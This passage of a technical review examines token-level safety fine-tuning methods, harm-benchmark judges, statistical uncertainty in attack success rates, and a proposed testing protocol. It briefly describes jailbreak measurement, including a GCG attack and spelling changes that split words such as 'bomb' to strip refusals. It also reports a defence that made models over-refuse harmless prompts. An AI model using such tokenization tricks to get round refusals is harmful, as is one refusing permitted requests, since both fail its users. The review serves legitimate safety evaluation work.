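| DPO | 76.2% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
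| SePO | 80.5% | 65.7% | 62.1% |
| T-REG | 83.6% | 68.2% | 64.1% |
| TLRS-DPO | 86.8% | 70.6% | 67.5% |

T-REG, the strongest baseline, uses token rewards that the model generates itself. TLRS-DPO beat it by 3.2 points on safety and by similar amounts on the other two tests. Ji and Wan averaged three runs for each method, but they didn't test over-refusal or report a safety figure for the model before preference training.

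It's hard to credit these gains to the selection of risky tokens, because the ordinary DPO term still penalises every rejected token. DPO also tends to make most rejected tokens less likely, which sets their risk to zero. Once more than half of the tokens in a response have zero risk, the median, the typical distance and the threshold are also zero, so every token is selected. The extra penalty then acts on every token that has become more likely, however slightly.

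The risk score also tracks increases in a word's probability during training, not how harmful the word is. If the reference model that training starts from already gives a harmful word a probability of 0.6, the word has zero risk until training raises that probability. The extra term therefore only discourages increases above the reference model, and ordinary DPO has to remove the harmful habits the model already has.

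### When the penalty hits wanted text

The main danger of any penalty is that it also lowers text the developer wants. Whether it does depends on how the updates overlap. Let gₜ be the gradient of a rejected token's log-probability and g⁺ that of the chosen response. A small step of size η that pushes the rejected token down changes the chosen response's log-probability by about

−η · (gₜ · g⁺)

Penalising the token makes the chosen response less likely if the two gradients point in similar directions, because their product is then positive, and more likely if they point in opposite directions.

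Dutulescu and colleagues turn this into a weight. For each rejected token they compute the product with its own chosen response and with the average over all chosen responses, and take the larger of the two, sₜ. The token's penalty in DPO is then multiplied by

wₜ = σ( −sₜ / max|s| )

where max|s| is the largest absolute score in that response. The weight always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, so the method never spares a token completely and at least somewhat weakens the penalty on all of them.

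The same word can get different weights because the gradients depend on context. In a rejected chemistry answer, "acid" received a low weight where it was correct and a high one where it was wrong. Correctly copied drug names in another rejected answer also received low weights.

With the usual β of 0.1, the method raised OLMo 3 7B's average score on 11 tests of maths, reasoning, coding and knowledge from 41.0% to 42.0%. Its learning rate was five times that of the DPO baseline, so this small gain may not come from the weighting. A more informative experiment used the same learning rate for both methods and lowered β. Ordinary DPO did best at a β of about 0.02 and collapsed at 0.002, while the weighted version kept improving as β fell.

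Two controls at β = 0.002 help to explain the difference:

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 tests | HumanEval+ (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| From gradients | 47.8% | 75.4% |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.7% | 62.4% |
| Random | 44.5% | 53.9% |

Roughly halving the penalty on every token prevented most of the collapse. Choosing which tokens to penalize added 2 points on average and 13 on coding, where a rejected program often shares a lot of correct code with the chosen one. Computing the gradient weights took 63 processor-hours, compared with 40 for a training run. A weaker penalty on the rejected side needs no extra computation, so it is a reasonable first thing to try when DPO harms wanted text. A uniformly weaker penalty would also be a useful control for DPO with harm scores, since that method shrinks the total penalty too.

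Dutulescu and colleagues ran no safety tests, and safety data could be harder to handle. The chosen response in such data is often a short refusal, which has very little in common with a long harmful answer. Harmless explanations in that answer might then resemble nothing in the refusal, so only the average over all chosen responses would protect them. A dataset with many ordinary helpful answers would probably protect them better than one made up of refusals.

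### Masking or penalising

Masking is the better default for a model that is already safe, partly because labelling mistakes do less harm. Masking a harmless word by mistake wastes one example of it, while penalising it teaches the model to avoid the word. Penalising can go wrong quickly. When Coalson and colleagues increased the share of penalised tokens from 2% to 2.5%, perplexity jumped from 21.9 to 26.3.

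Penalising makes sense when the model already produces harmful text, or when the labels miss so much of it that the model keeps learning it from the rest of the data. It also needs fewer labels than masking. Pythia-410M produced toxic text for 28% of prompts when 5 million tokens were penalised, about the same as when 20 million were masked, and at about the same perplexity. Penalising all 20 million made the model safer than masking did.

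When Coalson and colleagues set λ above 1, their models began to repeat the same tokens endlessly, and measured toxicity rose above 80%. The unlikelihood penalty is probably safer than a negative weight on the ordinary loss because it fades as the token's probability falls, though they didn't test it.

A developer can also combine penalising and masking by penalising only the tokens that a classifier flags with the most confidence and masking the uncertain ones. Wang and colleagues did something close to this, but trained normally on the uncertain tokens. Their results suggest looking for damage in harmless text that resembles the harmful text. Wanted text was harmed only on clean Reddit posts, which are similar to the toxic ones in style and subject. On general text, the penalised and masked models had almost identical perplexities of 10.83 and 10.82.

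## Measuring harm and helpfulness across model families

Most safety results for selective methods come from a few hundred test prompts, one automatic judge and one training run per setting. Such limited evidence is common outside safety research too. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a method lowers ASR from 20% to 10% in such a test, the cause may be a lucky run or a judge that misclassifies the new model's answers.

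### The tests and what their judges count

A harm test consists of a set of prompts and a judge. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or a general language model with written instructions. These are the main tests in work on fine-tuning:

| Test | Prompts | Common judge, and what it counts |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 330 harmful requests in 11 categories | A GPT-4 model scores harm from 1 to 5, and some papers count only the 5s |
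| AdvBench | 520 harmful requests | A phrase list counts every answer without a stock refusal |
| HarmBench | 400 harmful requests | A classifier counts clear instances of the requested behaviour |
| StrongReject | 313 harmful requests | A fine-tuned model scores harm from 0 to 1, often with a cutoff of 0.5 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests | A language model labels each answer harmful or not |
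| SORRY-Bench | 440 harmful requests in 44 categories | A fine-tuned Mistral 7B counts answers that help with the request |
| XSTest | 250 harmless requests that look dangerous, 200 harmful ones | A person or model labels each answer as a refusal or not |

XSTest is the usual test for over-refusal, but only its 250 harmless prompts measure it. The other 200 are harmful, so a refusal rate over all 450 prompts also counts correct refusals.

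Researchers often take the prompts from one test and the judge from another. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, the paper on PACT, used prompts from HarmBench, StrongReject and JailbreakBench but had Llama Guard 3 label all the answers. Its HarmBench figures therefore measure something different from those produced by HarmBench's own classifier.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, give an example of the difference. When they asked Llama 3 for fake news, it wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody.

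Utility tests are easier to score. Software can compare a GSM8K answer with the correct number, check a news category, or run a HumanEval program. But a utility test can also miss serious damage. Li and colleagues, who developed TOSS, found that ordinary fine-tuning on their partly harmful data lowered Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, only from 64.7% to 63.0%. The same fine-tuning lowered its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 47.1% to 15.9%. After fine-tuning with TOSS, the TruthfulQA score was 45.8%.

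### How much the judge matters

Wan and colleagues gave identical answers to eight judges. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the 520 AdvBench requests, and one author read all 1,040 answers to the GCG attack. By that author's criteria, 48 were harmful. Four of the judges made the following errors:

| Judge | Harmful answers missed (of 48) | Other answers flagged (of 992) |
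|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

Errors of this size can change a result considerably. If a model gives harmful answers to 12.5% of requests, the measured ASR at these error rates would be about 13.5% with Llama Guard 3 and 7.6% with the HarmBench classifier.

The ranking of the two models depended on the judge. The HarmBench classifier gave an ASR of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The classifier missed many fake-news answers from Llama 3, and the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

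The ASR also depends on the cutoff for counting a response as harmful. Wan and colleagues used a judge that scores harm from 1 to 5, and the ASR was 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above but 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, most of which were clear failures of the attack. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concentrated on difficult cases like these, using 6,642 human-labelled answers that a StrongReject judge had flagged as harmful. On these, four other judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Their accuracy would be much higher on an ordinary test, because plain refusals are easy to recognise, but a well-defended model's ASR depends mostly on the difficult cases.

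The study also lists a change in the model being judged as a cause of judge errors. This is a particular concern in fine-tuning experiments because each method produces a model with a somewhat different style. A judge that works well on the original model's answers may do worse on the fine-tuned models' answers.

Replacing an old judge with a newer one can also change the scores. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety tests, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 as judges of the same 190 answers. They agreed on 83.7% of the answers, but GPT-4o labeled 12.1% as full compliance and GPT-5.2 only 4.7%. The main experiments on TOSS, TAME and dynamic safety shaping used GPT-4o as the judge.

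Bad advice is harder to judge than openly violent content. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. This is a problem for in-domain results in emergent-misalignment research, because the models are often trained on subtly wrong medical, legal or financial advice.

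Rankings are usually more reliable than absolute scores. Li, Liu and Wu (2026) report in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* that their rankings were stable across three judges, while the absolute attack success rates were reliable only to within 18 percentage points. A large gap between two methods in the same paper is therefore fairly good evidence that the methods differ, but a gap of the same size between two papers may come entirely from differences between the judges.

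### Why three common scores don't share a scale

A win rate and an ASR can give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose a new model gives harmful answers to 50% of requests and its opponent to 90%, independently of each other. On 45% of requests, only the new model is safe, and it should win. On another 45% both answers are harmful, and on 5% both are safe, so the judge has to choose on other grounds, such as the degree of harm or the tone. Depending on those choices, the win rate could be anywhere from 45% to 95%.

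TOSS could have a win rate of 90.8% and an ASR of 53.0% in the same test because its opponent, with an ASR of 87.6%, was easy to beat.

A misalignment rate is measured on harmless questions, so it doesn't show whether the model refuses harmful requests. Incoherent answers don't count as misaligned, so the rate can also fall when the model writes more nonsense. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, the undefended model gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time and incoherent ones 18.1% of the time. Among coherent answers alone, the misalignment rate would be about 23%.

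Within a single experiment, one useful figure is the share of the damage that a method prevents:

(ASR after ordinary training − ASR with the method) / (ASR after ordinary training − original ASR)

For PACT on Qwen2.5-7B with AG News, this is (95.0 − 13.5) / (95.0 − 7.0), or 93%. For Llama-3.1-8B with GSM8K it is 112%, which means the model complied with fewer harmful requests than before fine-tuning. A figure above 100% is a reason to check for over-refusal. The calculation isn't possible for TOSS, because its safety tables leave out the original models.

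### The uncertainty in one percentage

PACT's HarmBench ASR of 13.5% probably means 27 harmful answers to 200 prompts. The standard error of a share p measured on n prompts is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

which here is 2.4 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% range of about 9% to 18%. The best baseline on the same task had an ASR of 45.5%, far outside this range, so PACT's lead is safe from this kind of chance. But the range easily includes 10.5%, the result for PACT without its position decay, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the decay helps or hurts.

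The simple formula fails near zero. For PACT's ASR of 0% on Llama-3.1-8B, it gives a range of zero width. The Wilson interval, which Wan and colleagues use, gives 0% to 1.9% for 200 prompts.

When two methods answer the same prompts, a better comparison counts the prompts on which only one of them gives a harmful answer. Suppose that, out of 200 prompts, only method A gives a harmful answer on 12 and only method B on 6. B's ASR is then 3 percentage points lower. But if each of those 18 prompts were equally likely to favor either method, a split at least this uneven would occur about 24% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that B is less harmful.

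Repeated answers to a few questions add less information than answers to new questions. In TAME, ordinary fine-tuning made 8.6% of Llama's 800 answers misaligned, but those answers came from only eight questions. Treating the answers as independent would give a 95% range of about 7% to 11%. Masud and Parvez resampled the questions as well as the answers and got a range of 3.0% to 14.9%.

None of these ranges includes the variation between training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured that variation by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on the harmless datasets Dolly and Alpaca, with five random seeds for each combination, and testing every model on SORRY-Bench. The largest difference was for Llama after four passes over Dolly, when it complied with 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another.

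Some of that spread came from randomness in generating the answers. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the model choose words partly at random, the results varied, more so for fine-tuned models than for the originals. That setting also raised Llama's average harm score compared with a temperature of 0, but made no clear difference for Mistral. Comparisons between methods should therefore use the same temperature.

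Variation between runs can double the uncertainty. Suppose results from different seeds have a standard deviation of 4 points, which is plausible given the seed differences that Cao and colleagues found. Combining this with the 2.4-point standard error from the prompts gives a total standard error of 4.7 points, which widens the range around 13.5% to about 4% to 23%. Averaging five runs would narrow it to about 8% to 19%. More runs would help little after that, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 200 prompts.

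ASR also doesn't measure how harmful the answers are. Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech. After training on Dolly, Mistral and Llama both complied more often, but the average toxicity of their answers rose for Mistral and changed much less for Llama.

### A suspicious ceiling on JailbreakBench

In the PACT experiments, badly damaged models reached an attack success rate (ASR) of about 95% on HarmBench but never more than 54.5% on JailbreakBench. Under the most damaging training, Qwen, Llama and Gemma all stopped between 51% and 55% on JailbreakBench. Harder prompts could explain why these scores were lower than on HarmBench, but not why they were so similar.

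The 100 harmless prompts in JailbreakBench are a likely explanation. All but one of the JailbreakBench figures in PACT's results are multiples of half a percentage point, which fits 200 answers per model. If the researchers included every prompt, a model that complied with all the harmful requests and answered all the harmless ones safely would score 50%. A score of 54.5% would mean that Llama Guard 3 flagged 109 of the 200 answers, for example 95 to harmful requests and 14 to harmless ones.

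This is an inference. The paper describes its test prompts only as harmful, and two answers to each of the 100 harmful prompts would also produce half-point steps, though that would not explain the ceiling.

If the inference is right, the real rates on harmful requests could be nearly twice those published. For example, PACT's 11.0% for Qwen on GSM8K would be as high as 22% if all the flagged answers were to harmful requests. The ranking of the methods would probably change little. But refusing a harmless prompt would count as safe, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The team could also measure over-refusal using the answers it would already have to 100 harmless prompts.

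### Matching task performance before comparing safety

A method can look safe because it hardly trained the model. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should choose training settings by task accuracy before comparing safety. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on five harmless datasets, with four LoRA settings and five passes over the data. They then asked each resulting model 1,840 harmful questions from several tests and used Llama Guard 3 as the main judge.

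Their results show that a model can be scored as less safe when it has actually become less capable. After training on ARC, a dataset of multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers, Qwen3-4B often answered harmful questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of those answers unsafe, and the model's measured harm rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Replying "B" to a request for bomb-making instructions is unhelpful, but it gives the user no dangerous information.

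Incoherent answers can raise an attack success rate (ASR) even though they lower a misalignment rate. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the answers' perplexity next to the safety score.

False alarms of this kind were probably rare in PACT, even though its AG News task also has very short answers and its judge was also Llama Guard 3. When the AG News data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning gave a HarmBench ASR of 8.0%.

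The choice of safety test also changed some conclusions. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench prompts but less safe on a set of clearly harmful prompts from BeaverTails. As Llama-3.2-1B trained for longer on Alpaca, its harm rate fell while its compliance rate rose, which is possible because a model can comply with a harmful request and still write something harmless.

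### Safe LoRA in two model families

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared ordinary LoRA with Safe LoRA. They report both the most accurate version of Safe LoRA and the safest, but only the most accurate version of ordinary LoRA, so the fairest comparison is between the most accurate version of each. Each table cell gives the result for ordinary LoRA, then for Safe LoRA. Science10k is a set of 10,000 science questions with worked answers.

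| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Harm after GSM8K | Science10k accuracy | Harm after Science10k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.8% → 32.7% | 11.2% → 7.2% | 55.4% → 47.4% | 10.8% → 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% → 67.8% | 6.9% → 3.2% | 74.1% → 69.9% | 3.6% → 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8% → 79.1% | 8.5% → 6.9% | 75.3% → 76.8% | 14.2% → 8.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8% → 81.6% | 7.0% → 5.9% | 77.7% → 75.9% | 5.7% → 9.7% |

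On GSM8K, Safe LoRA made all four models safer, but it lowered accuracy for Llama and raised it for Qwen. On Science10k, it made both 8B models less accurate and less safe but made both smaller models safer. The effect depends on the model family, the dataset and possibly model size. Someone who tested Safe LoRA only on Llama and GSM8K would have found a gain in safety with a modest loss of accuracy, and would have missed the failures on Science10k.

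Choosing the safest version would have given a lower harm rate, only 2.5% for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. But that version's accuracy was 49.7%, not far above the original model's 45.9%, so it had learned little of the task.

### How researchers tested the main selective methods

Four of the methods in the preceding sections show how much the experiments differ. Dynamic shaping comes from *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*.

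| | TOSS | TAME | Dynamic shaping | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model families | Llama | Llama, Qwen | Llama, Gemma, Granite, Qwen | Qwen, Llama, Gemma |
| Sizes trained | 1B–8B | 1B and 1.5B | 1B–8B | 1B–9B |
| Harmful or flawed share of data | About 20%, with tests from 0% to 70% | 100% | 0% to 100% | Mostly 10%, with tests at 0% and 5% |
| Main safety measure | Win rate | Misalignment rate | Share of safe answers | ASR |
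| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 |
| Training runs reported per setting | One | One | One | One |
| Over-refusal test | Ordinary instructions only | None | None | None |

No two of these experiments use the same measure on the same kind of data, so the papers' results are not a sound basis for ranking the four methods. None of the papers reports results for several seeds or tests how models respond to harmless requests that look dangerous.

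Some other studies did better on individual points. The DataShield comparison, which included TOSS, averaged results over several seeds, and the SafeHold study tested refusals on XSTest. But SafeHold's customer data contained only harmful examples, so those experiments don't show whether a model could learn a useful task at the same time.

The tested models are also fairly small. The largest one trained with a selective safety method was Llama-3-70B, a base model trained to say "sorry" at every position of a harmful answer. Among methods for protecting a model that is already safe, PACT was tested on models of up to 9B parameters, and the DataShield study scored data for a 27B model. Thinking Machines Lab's customers, by contrast, can fine-tune models with up to 1 trillion parameters.

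The newest models in these protection experiments are Qwen3 and Gemma 3, both from 2025. Qwen3.5-4B appears only in a test of Safe LoRA and AsFT, which restrict weights instead of selecting tokens.

### Moving a method to another family

A token mask is a list of positions, so it only fits text that was tokenized the same way. One tokenizer might store "unnecessary" as a single token and another as "un" and "necessary", so the positions after that word would no longer match. Masud and Parvez could use scores from an 8B Llama model to mask data for a 1B Llama model because both split text identically, but they computed new scores for Qwen.

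A developer could instead record the masked characters and then mask every token that overlaps them. This might work, since Masud and Parvez found a correlation of 0.72 between their Llama and Qwen scores over short stretches of text. But they didn't train a model with a converted mask, and the poor results of TOSS masks in other families are a reason to doubt it. Even two models with the same tokenizer may lose their refusals because of different text.

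Methods that protect particular words have to find those words again for each vocabulary. PACT's top safety tokens, for example, differed between Qwen and Llama. PACT also compares the aligned model with a base model, which must have the same vocabulary and should ideally be the exact model that the developer aligned. If the base model comes from a different release, the differences between the two also reflect unrelated changes in training. If the developer published only the chat model, the comparison isn't possible.

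Tokenization can also weaken refusals directly. Small spelling changes can split a word such as "bomb" into unfamiliar pieces but leave it readable to people. Li, Liu and Wu tested such changes on models from Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral. The changes removed the refusal at the first token for 80–100% of the HarmBench prompts that the models had refused, but only 48% of those cases led to harmful text. A test based only on the first token would therefore have counted about twice as many harmful outputs as the models produced.

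They also fine-tuned the models on prompts broken up in this way. This stopped the attack on three of the five models, but only by making them refuse harmless prompts as well, which ASR alone would not have shown.

### A minimum protocol

A convincing test of a selective method would include at least the following:

1. Choose a task with answers that software can check. Set the learning rate, number of passes and strength of each method by accuracy on held-out task examples, and compare safety at equal accuracy.
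2. Test the original model, ordinary fine-tuning with the same warm-up, and a whole-response method that has access to the same scores or safety examples.
3. For a masking method, add one random mask that covers the same number of tokens and another that removes the same amount of loss.
4. Train every version with at least five seeds and publish each result. Calculate ranges that cover both prompts and seeds.
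5. Use two harm tests and two judges, and state the cutoff and temperature. Have people label a sample of answers from every version, including answers on which the judges disagree.
6. Measure refusals of ordinary harmless requests and of harmless requests that look dangerous. Check that the answers are coherent.
7. Repeat the experiment in two families with different tokenizers, and in a larger model from at least one of them.

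The two random masks rule out different explanations. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and a scoring method masks 40 with an average loss of 2.5, leaving 60 with an average loss of 0.5. This removes 100 of the 130 units of loss, while masking 40 random tokens would remove about 52. If the scored mask makes the model safer than the random one does, the reason may just be that the model had less left to learn. Masud and Parvez acknowledge this limitation of their random mask.

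A random mask would have to cover about 77 tokens to remove 100 units of loss, which would leave far less text to train on. A better control matches the scored mask in both the number of tokens masked and the loss removed. The researcher sorts all the tokens in the dataset into narrow bands by their loss under the starting model and, within each band, masks as many random tokens as the scored mask does. If the scored mask covers nearly every token in the high-loss bands, the two masks will be almost identical, and the experiment can't separate the effect of masking harmful tokens from the effect of masking high-loss ones. The researcher should report how much the masks overlap, and try a smaller mask if the overlap is large.

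For a masking method, this means training five versions: ordinary fine-tuning, the whole-response method, the scored mask and the two random masks. With five seeds and two families, this takes 50 training runs for each dataset, not counting tests at different strengths or in a larger model. Cao and colleagues trained 138 models for their study of harmless fine-tuning, so an experiment of this size is feasible with LoRA.
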